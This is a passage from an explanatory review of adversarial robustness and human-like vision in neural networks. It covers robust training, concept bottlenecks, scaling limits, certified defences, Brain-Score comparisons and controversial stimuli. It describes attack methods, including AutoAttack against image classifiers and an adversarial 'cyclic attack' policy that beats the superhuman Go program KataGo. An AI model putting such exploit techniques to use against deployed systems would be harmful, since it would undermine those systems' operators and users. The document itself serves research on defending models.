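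To see why, suppose a network has two input directions, and its gradient is 3 in the on-manifold direction and 1 in the off-manifold direction. The off-manifold part makes up 1²/(3² + 1²), or 10%, of the gradient's squared length. If random noise is equally strong in both directions, the average squared change in the score is proportional to 3² + 1², and the off-manifold noise again accounts for 10% of it. The same two gradient components therefore determine both how readable the gradient is and how robust the network is to off-manifold noise relative to on-manifold noise.

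They argue that robust training produces this pattern because a network can become less sensitive to static with little effect on its classification loss. The training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but reducing sensitivity raises the classification loss only in directions the network uses to tell the classes apart. The best possible classifier would behave similarly, since it would respond only to the parts of a picture that carry information about its class.

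Tests on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training fit this account. As the researchers strengthened the training, the models first became less sensitive to off-manifold changes, and only later to on-manifold changes, when accuracy fell too. The models' gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model at an intermediate training strength and became less readable beyond it, so more robustness does not always mean better explanations.

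This account also explains why Ganz and colleagues' method works. A diffusion model's directions lie close to the manifold, so training a network's gradients to match them makes the network much less sensitive to static. However, Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robust training always has this effect, and they measured readability by computed visual similarity, not human ratings.

Adversarial training can also make gradients look cleaner for a reason unrelated to human vision, which is the norm used to limit the attacker. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and so can change a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but the attacker can shift the score by ε with the first and by about 1.4ε with the second. Training against this attacker therefore favours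 gradients concentrated in a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit of many training examples and weak attacks. The training objective it analyses is closely related to adversarial training but not always identical to it.

A map that looks tidy can still show which pixels are useful. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, then compares how well new networks learn from the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. Robust networks' gradients separated useful pixels from useless ones considerably better than standard networks' gradients, and stronger adversarial training widened the difference. This test does not depend on whether the map looks right, but it shows only which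 pixels are useful to a new network. The original network may have used others.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the original network more directly by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Compared with a standard network, a robust one was affected much less by noise on the letter than by noise on the digit. Its gradients were readable, and it relied on the digit. Among the methods that change gradients, adversarial training therefore has the best evidence that its explanations are both plausible and faithful.

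### Testing whether people understand the units

None of these experiments asked people to use an explanation to predict what a network would do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for individual units. It showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation looks good, because a sensible but wrong idea of what the unit detects leads to wrong predictions.

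The study covered 767 units in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to understand, and none of the modern networks did better than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. In 2024, Zimmermann and others replaced the human participants with an automatic measure and applied it to 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. Scale alone has therefore not produced human-like units. These results support training models deliberately for interpretability, but they don't show that the training has to copy people.

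The evidence that robust networks have more understandable units is less direct. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) treats this as established, citing 2019 work that found units matching recognisable concepts in adversarially trained networks. That work relied on visualisations, which are more open to interpretation than predictions about new pictures. Gorton and Lewis's own comparison of robust and standard networks used a computed score and no human participants.

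### Concept bottleneck models

Training a network to match a heat map constrains which parts of a picture it uses, but not which features it detects there. A concept bottleneck model also constrains the features, by basing every decision on concepts that people have chosen. It first predicts the concepts from the picture, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and then the label from the concepts alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. For example, a model for identifying birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape before predicting the species. A person can read these estimates, correct a wrong one and see whether the predicted species changes.

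Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* in 2020. How much accuracy the bottleneck lost depended on the task and on how they trained the two stages. In identifying 200 bird species, the error rose from about 17% for a standard network to about 20% when they trained the stages together and 24% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs that doctors already use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Restricting a model to a list of concepts reduces accuracy less when the list contains most of the information the task requires. The method also requires people to label those concepts in the training data.

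The explanations can also be less faithful than they look because of concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose two species both have red wings, so the correct value for "red wings" is 1 for each. If the first stage outputs 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, the second stage can use the difference to tell them apart, though the explanation would mention only wing colour. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its concepts concerned only digits that were missing from the data, yet it did much better than chance.

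Training the stages together encourages leakage, because the first stage can then adjust its outputs to help predict the final label. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents this but discards real uncertainty and can lower accuracy. The bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the listed numbers, but a number may not mean what its name suggests. The bottleneck also gives no particular protection against attacks, because the first stage is an ordinary network that may detect "red wings" from non-robust features.

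### Changing the model or decoding it afterwards

If Ilyas and colleagues are right that no explanation of a standard network can be both faithful and plausible, work on interpretability has to begin during training. The alternative is that the features are meaningful but hard to read because of how the network stores them.

Superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, would have this effect. Each feature has its own direction in the network's internal space, but the directions overlap. This usually works because only a few features are active in any one picture. But if each unit takes part in many features, no unit has a clear meaning by itself. An attacker can also exploit the overlap. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the feature "dog" by 0.1. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.2 adds only 0.02 to "dog", but activating all 50 at that strength adds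 1.0, as if a dog were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, roughly halving the average overlap between features in the networks they compared closely.

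Nobody can measure superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders for ResNet-18. These learn a large dictionary of features and try to reconstruct the network's activity for each picture from only a few of them, here 8, 16 or 32. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But robust networks may discard fine detail, which would leave less to reconstruct. They also could not vary superposition in ResNet-18, so the experiment does not show that superposition makes large networks vulnerable.

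On their account, networks in the mislabelled-picture experiment might have learned real classes because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, rather than because they contain patterns foreign to people. If so, a good enough dictionary could separate the features after training, and the training itself would not need to be human-like. This objection to Ilyas and colleagues is promising but so far incomplete. Accurate reconstruction does not show that people understand the dictionary's features. The robust networks were also easier to decompose, which suggests that changing the training helps even if decoding is possible.

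More recent evidence makes decoding alone look less adequate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to a network's perceptual manifolds having far too many dimensions. The perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. Sampled images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to people, as did images it matched to a meaningless string of letters. More robust networks had manifolds with fewer dimensions, which lay further from random images.

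These are correlations, so they do not establish that the extra dimensions cause the vulnerability. The vulnerability would remain even if a dictionary explained exactly why CLIP accepts a picture of static as a bedroom. Removing it requires a different model, although the robust networks in these comparisons came closer to human categories without training on human attention or concepts.

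## What technical defences achieve without copying people

The most robust image classifiers today get their robustness from adversarial training, so any human-like bias meant to improve robustness should be compared with it. Randomized smoothing, which also copies nothing from people, protects against smaller changes, but that protection can be proved mathematically. Both defences assume that an attacker can make only limited changes. In the game of Go, where attackers have no such limit, they have beaten very strong AI systems.

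### The current records

The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard from selected years, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The network in the last row still held the record in April 2026.

| Year | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
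| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Both accuracies rose together, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. Much of the recent progress came from extra training data. The 2023 network used 50 million synthetic pictures and the 2024 network used 300 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. For comparison, attacks adapted to the eye-inspired *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence cut its accuracy to 10.9% at the same limit.

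Robustness is harder to achieve with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the leading network has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

ImageNet researchers normally use a smaller limit, 4/255. One of the best networks is Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives its accuracy as 79.7% on clean pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack. These figures come from 1,000 pictures, so the AutoAttack figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The network was 63.9% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack, and the close agreement between the two attacks suggests that the robustness estimate is reliable. Training took 300 passes through the data, with a three-step attack on every picture in each pass.

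A larger network, with a billion parameters and trained on a dataset of a billion pictures, has done better still. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. The figure comes from the network's developers, and the network is not among the 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*.

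### How far scale could go

If more data and larger networks keep helping, scale alone might eventually solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this idea and built the record CIFAR-10 network in the process. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results:

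$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss on test pictures, which combines errors on clean and attacked ones. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grow. E stays the same however large the network and the dataset become.

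In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones. With perfect synthetic pictures, the fitted value of E was about 0.48. The formula predicts a loss of 0.53 at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is thousands of times the compute used for the record network. Adding more compute beyond that point would reduce the loss only slightly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the lowest possible loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

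The formula also gives the best network size and number of pictures for a given amount of compute. The size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.48, and the number of pictures as compute to the power 0.52. With 100 times the compute, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many pictures. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of one of them reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same compute, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

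Even with better planning, human-level robustness remains impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute used to set the robustness record. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

The estimate is very rough, since all their experiments together used little more than 10²² operations. They also studied only one family of networks, one training recipe and one small dataset, so the predicted limit applies to adversarial training as researchers practised it in 2024. A better algorithm or architecture could change it. Their results are still good evidence against waiting for scale alone to solve the problem.

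### Attacks that change what people see

The predicted limit of 90% made Bartoldson and colleagues suspect that some attacked pictures no longer showed the object named in the label, because a perfect classifier should be able to reach 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, tried to classify those 2,629 pictures.

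The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44%. Every person did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attacks made the pictures harder for people too. If people could correctly classify all the pictures the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicts.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

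These 727 pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer see the original class. Removing them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the gap between networks and people, but a gap remains after the removal. The network still failed on 1,902 pictures that the raters could classify, about a fifth of the valid ones.

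The human figures are less certain than the network's, partly because all three people tested belonged to the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the human scores do not show how people would cope with an attack designed to fool people. The two 90% figures may match partly by coincidence, since an attack on a different network would produce different pictures.

### Progress since 2024

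A later result on CIFAR-10 looks like a new record only under the weaker of two attacks. The method, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that replaced the new operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. For an earlier network, accuracy appeared to rise from 71.07% to 72.08% but was 68.94% under the stronger attack.

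This is a smaller version of the problem that exposed many of the biologically inspired defences. It also affects the ImageNet ranking, because Bunzel uses unadjusted AutoAttack scores. The top network in that ranking, a Swin-L with MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. The plain Swin-L is a safer reference point.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries dated 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have run out of feasible improvements or moved on to other problems, but the leaderboard doesn't show which. The gap between models and people remains, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, from March 2026, describes neural networks as "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

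### A guarantee from random noise

Robust accuracy is always an upper estimate. Randomized smoothing, the method behind R-Blur's certified accuracy, gives a lower estimate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard form of its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose the noise added to each copy of a picture is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network chooses the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. No change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below R can then alter the most common answer, where

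$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28. With a σ of 0.5, the certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. Changing the picture moves the centre of the cloud, but the old and new clouds still overlap, which limits how much the probabilities can change. In this example, a change of length r can at worst lower the top class's probability to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5) and raise the runner-up's to Φ(−1.28 + r/0.5). At a length of 0.32, the worst case is 74% for the top class and 26% for the runner-up. At 0.64, both could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

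This reasoning uses only the probabilities and no details of the network. It therefore applies to networks of any size.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Larger radii needed stronger noise, which made the pictures harder to classify. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the added noise with a diffusion model and then used an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71%.

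The certificate covers only small changes to an image. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so a change at the certified radius of 0.64, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a colour step. Changing every value by 4/255, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows attackers to do, produces a change of length 6.1, almost ten times the radius. Rotating the picture slightly or putting a sticker on the object will usually exceed the radius too, though either change would hardly confuse people.

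Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network, and estimating them from a finite number of noisy copies also limits the radius. With a σ of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is only about 1.9 even if the classifier gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies. A certificate shows only that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

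Other methods can prove robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, an opponent may make any legal move, so the rules define the threat model. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. If great skill made a program robust, KataGo should be very hard to exploit.

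In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained another program specifically to beat it. The attacker learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It had not learned to play Go well, and human amateurs could beat it.

The most important strategy is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. A competent human player would notice the danger much earlier. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other superhuman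 Go programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions with cyclic attacks | 91 |
| Repeated rounds of adversarial training against new attackers | 81 |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78 |

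Some defences protected KataGo against known attacks, but none withstood the new attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, which suggests that the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger. The transformer result also makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Win rates depend on how many positions a program examines before each move, so the small differences between the defences do not reliably rank them.

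These results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee sensible behaviour in the worst case. They are weaker evidence that human players are robust in general, because the attackers could play a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can train against a human player in that way. None of the defences tried to teach KataGo the concepts that people use, so the experiments do not show whether a human-like bias would have helped.

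### Attacks outside the threat model

A defender rarely knows which attack will come next. The Go results are an extreme case of this problem, but image classifiers have it too. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Worst-case robustness across all the attacks was below the accuracy of random guessing. This is a severe test, because a model counts as failing if any one attack succeeds, but a real attacker can also choose the method that works.

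Scale seems to help somewhat. The billion-parameter network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and it also beat the previous best results for networks trained that way under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, by 14.2 and 12.9 percentage points. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) But these attacks make only small changes to natural photographs. Adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about pictures that differ more from the photographs, as Reznik and colleagues point out. These results therefore don't show whether the network classifies such pictures as people do.

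Defending a model against attacks can make it less resistant to ordinary image damage. In the comparison by Dapello and colleagues, adversarial training made ResNet-50 less accurate on corrupted pictures.

### The cost in compute and clean accuracy

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing require extra computation at different stages. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10, each step of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The finished network takes no more computation to run than any other of its size. Randomized smoothing requires little computation during training, but certifying one picture can take 100,000 passes through the network.

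Defences also reduce clean accuracy, but this loss is often hard to see in papers on robustness because they compare a new defence only with earlier ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The middle column includes only robust networks that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture and known accuracy. The last column compares the ten most robust networks on each test with the best ordinary network of any kind.

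| Test | Loss against the same architecture | Loss of the ten most robust networks against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 14.0 | 21.2 |

The middle column gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary networks may also have better architectures or more training data. The estimate is still approximate, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from different publications. The accuracies for many ImageNet networks also reflect older training recipes, and a modern recipe could make the loss look larger.

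The record CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of clean pictures, more than 12 times the 0.5% that the best ordinary network misclassifies. Someone who does not expect an attack would be accepting those extra errors for protection they may never need. The record network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the smaller ordinary network that RobustBench uses as a baseline, which scores 94.78%. But it needed 300 million synthetic pictures and a much larger architecture to come that close, so on CIFAR-10 developers now use more data and compute to avoid some of the loss in clean accuracy that robustness would otherwise cause.

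## Whether robust models and human-like models are the same models

If networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that people ignore, the most human-like networks should be the most robust, and the most robust networks should classify pictures as people do. Researchers can test both predictions on the hundreds of trained networks that are now public, and neither holds well. A network's average resemblance to people is a poor predictor of how well it withstands attacks. Adversarially trained networks resemble people in several ways that ordinary ones don't, but they also confidently give some pictures a label that nobody in a group of ten people chose.

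### Average human-likeness and robust accuracy

Brain-Score is a public library of tests that compare vision models with brains and people. Hoak and colleagues, in the version of their study published in January 2026, used 144 models from Brain-Score and their scores on 105 benchmarks. The neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, and the behavioural ones compare its answers and mistakes with people's. The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and otherwise altered pictures.

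The researchers averaged each model's scores within each group, then attacked the models with AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ limits. The table shows the percentage of the variation in robust accuracy that each average explained.

| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Behavioural similarity to people explained at most 6% of the variation in robustness, and neural similarity at most 9%. Even under the weakest attack, the engineering average, which reflects general competence, predicted robustness clearly better than either similarity measure. At the largest attack limit, none of the three measures had a statistically significant relationship with robustness.

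These attacks are all small, and the largest is only a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. At that limit, nearly every model without adversarial training would probably score close to zero. The relationships weakened as the attacks grew, so there is little reason to expect strong ones at 4/255, although part of the decline may come from more models having similar scores near zero.

The mix of models also limits the result. Most are convolutional networks, including many variants of ResNet and VGG, so they aren't 144 independent pieces of evidence. They also differ in architecture, data and training at once, which could hide a real effect of human-likeness. Shao and colleagues' experiments with brain recordings, which changed one network's training target and kept the rest the same, are better evidence about causes. Hoak and colleagues' result is more practical, showing that someone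 who needs a secure model can't find one by picking a high average score on Brain-Score.

### The benchmarks that predict more

Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with robust accuracy, since an average can hide useful individual tests. At the 1/255 limit, the best neural predictor was how well a model matched responses to natural textures in V2, the visual area after V1. The best engineering predictors measured how often a model classifies cue-conflict images by shape. Many behavioural benchmarks and most fMRI-based neural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger limits. The fMRI result is surprising because Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on fMRI data. Evidently, a model that scores well on an fMRI benchmark without such training is not necessarily more robust.

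The 105 benchmarks and three limits give 315 correlations. If no benchmark were related to robustness, about 16 of these correlations would still pass the usual 5% significance test, and the researchers describe no correction for this. The colour scale of their chart runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 across 144 independent models would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even in 315 attempts, so the strongest results are probably real. But a correlation of that size explains only 16% of the variation, and some of the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance.

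A more serious problem is that some of the models were adversarially trained. On the researchers' map, which placed models with similar benchmark scores close together, the robust models formed a tight cluster and the fragile ones were scattered. They concluded that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness, but the cluster may simply consist of adversarially trained models. Adversarial training raises both robustness and shape bias, so the two would correlate even if shape bias had no effect on robustness. Repeating the analysis without those models would help to show whether adversarial training explains the cluster. Gavrikov and Keuper found no such correlation among their ResNet-50s that had not been adversarially trained.

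### Pictures on which robust models disagree

The opposite prediction is that robust training makes a model categorise pictures as people do. Ordinary pictures are a weak test of this because good models and people mostly give the same correct answers. Reznik and colleagues therefore made controversial stimuli, pictures designed to make two models confidently disagree. A person's answer shows which model, if either, is closer to human judgment.

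To make a picture, the researchers chose two adversarially trained models, f and g, and gave each its own target class, for example "lion" for f and "garbage truck" for g. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

$$-\log f(\text{lion}\mid x) - \log g(\text{garbage truck}\mid x)$$

If each model gives its target a probability of 50%, the total is 1.39. If f gives the lion 99% but g gives the truck only 1%, the total rises to 4.62. It falls to 0.02 only when both models give their different targets 99%.

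The search adjusted the 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. It ran for up to 500 rounds, trying 22 candidates in each and moving towards the better ones. It used only the models' output probabilities, not their gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Using BigGAN also kept the pictures object-like. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had instead searched over pixels directly, and for pairs of robust models their search often produced pictures in which people could recognise nothing.

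Reznik and colleagues used four models (six pairs) and eight classes (56 ordered pairs). They had three pictures for each combination of model pair and ordered class pair, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of them online, choosing between the two target classes and rating their confidence. Every picture received ten judgments. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on the pictures made to target it.

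| Model | Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 |

The models matched people's answers about as often as a coin toss would. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not too ambiguous for people. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the models agreed with them 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

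### How much the design forced the result

The design partly explains an agreement of 50%. People had only two options, one for each model, so every answer agreed with exactly one of them. The average across the four models therefore had to be 50%, as it is in the table.

The design did not force each model to score 50%. If one of them had drawn its category boundaries where people do, people would have agreed with it on most pictures, and the models compared with it would have scored well below half. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one model's probabilities, with realistic disagreement between individuals. That model then agreed with the simulated people 85.5 to 87.9% of the time. None of the four real models came near this, so none is clearly more human-like than the others.

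The experiment shows that each model makes confident mistakes that a search can find, but the figure does not measure how often the models differ from people in general. Two models that matched people on almost every picture could still score 50% on the few where they disagreed with each other, because the search looks for exactly those pictures.

A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids part of this problem, because the researchers had not used them to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with people, 67.2% of the time. Neither size nor robust accuracy predicted which models would agree most with people. Robust models disagree on these pictures, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. The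 comparison also favours people because nobody had searched for pictures that exploit one particular person's mistakes.

These results don't show that adversarial training failed at its own task, because most of the generated pictures are probably far from any training photograph. Reznik and colleagues suggest that models trained to generate pictures as well as label them might do better on such pictures. They cite 2024 work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators had a human-like shape bias and made errors similar to people's. Nobody has yet run the controversial-stimulus test on such models at ImageNet scale.

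### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Other experiments are more favourable to adversarial training. Vision scientists use the term metamers for physically different mixtures of light that look the same colour because they produce the same response in the eye. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks by altering random noise until it produced almost the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The network then has to give both images the same label. If it ignores only what people ignore, people should also be able to name the object in the altered noise.

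People usually couldn't recognise the networks' metamers, which are inputs generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural input. For ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy at choosing among 16 categories fell to near chance for metamers from the last stages, and many of these pictures looked like noise. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words and with networks trained without labels. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network they remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures. How recognisable a network's metamers were also did not track how vulnerable it was to adversarial attacks, so a network can improve on one without improving equally on the other.

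Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), used an easier task to measure the effect of adversarial training. They showed people a picture that a network treated as equivalent to a photograph, and asked whether it looked more like the photograph or like the noise from which the search for the picture had started. People chose the photograph 5.3% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one. This is a large improvement, but a picture can look more like the photograph than like noise without looking much like the photograph.

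The researchers then searched for pictures that the network treated as equivalent to the photograph but that looked as different from it as possible. On these pictures, nearly all the networks, including adversarially trained ones, showed almost no alignment with people. This result is less secure than the surveys because a computed measure of visual similarity replaced human judges in both the search and the scoring, but it does fit what Reznik and colleagues found. Robust networks look much less human when researchers deliberately search for the differences.

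Changes to a picture that mislead robust networks can also mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), used adversarially trained networks to design small changes to pictures. The changes strongly disrupted people's choice of category, or moved it to one the researchers had picked, although people were thought to be insensitive to changes that small. Attacks on ordinary networks don't seem to affect human perception in this way. Robust networks must therefore share some sensitivities with people, but they could still draw many category boundaries in different places.

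### Shape bias in robust networks

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used the original cue-conflict images to test whether adversarial training makes networks prefer shape. They also tested AdvProp, which trains on both clean and attacked images. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in percent. The attack is seven steps of PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 3.

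| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.4 | 22.2 |
| AdvProp, weaker attacks | 77.3 | 69.0 | 31.8 |
| AdvProp, stronger attacks | 77.0 | 73.6 | 36.9 |
| Adversarial training | 57.9 | 36.1 | 70.4 |

Adversarial training more than tripled the network's shape bias, though it did not explicitly target shape. It also increased shape bias in two older networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

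The AdvProp rows are poor evidence either way until someone runs AutoAttack on those networks. The networks look the most robust and still mostly follow texture, which would make them a striking counterexample if their robustness were real. But their accuracy under attack is about twice that of adversarial training and barely below their clean accuracy. A seven-step attack is not enough to establish such a result, and gradient masking is a likely explanation.

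The adversarially trained networks also probably do not rely on shape for the reason people do. Chen and colleagues found that these networks' filters were generally smoother, which blocks fine noise, and that their individual units responded to simpler patterns such as colours and textures instead of objects. A network that cannot detect fine texture has to rely on the information that remains. The networks also became worse at recognising pictures cut into pieces and shuffled. On pictures that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly when intact, the ordinary network was 58.0% accurate after shuffling and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. Burgert and colleagues found that people cope well with shuffled pictures, so on this test adversarial training made the network less like people. Subramanian and colleagues found that robust networks also differ from people in using a wider band of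 spatial frequencies.

### Straighter paths through a video

Another resemblance concerns change over time. The pixels of a video usually change irregularly from frame to frame, even when an object moves smoothly. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that people's internal representation of natural videos follows a straighter path than the pixels do, which may make it easier to predict what comes next. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues measured whether the same is true of networks' representations in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023).

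If x_t is the representation of frame t, the step to it from the previous frame is v_t = x_t − x_{t−1}. The curvature at that frame is the angle between one step and the next:

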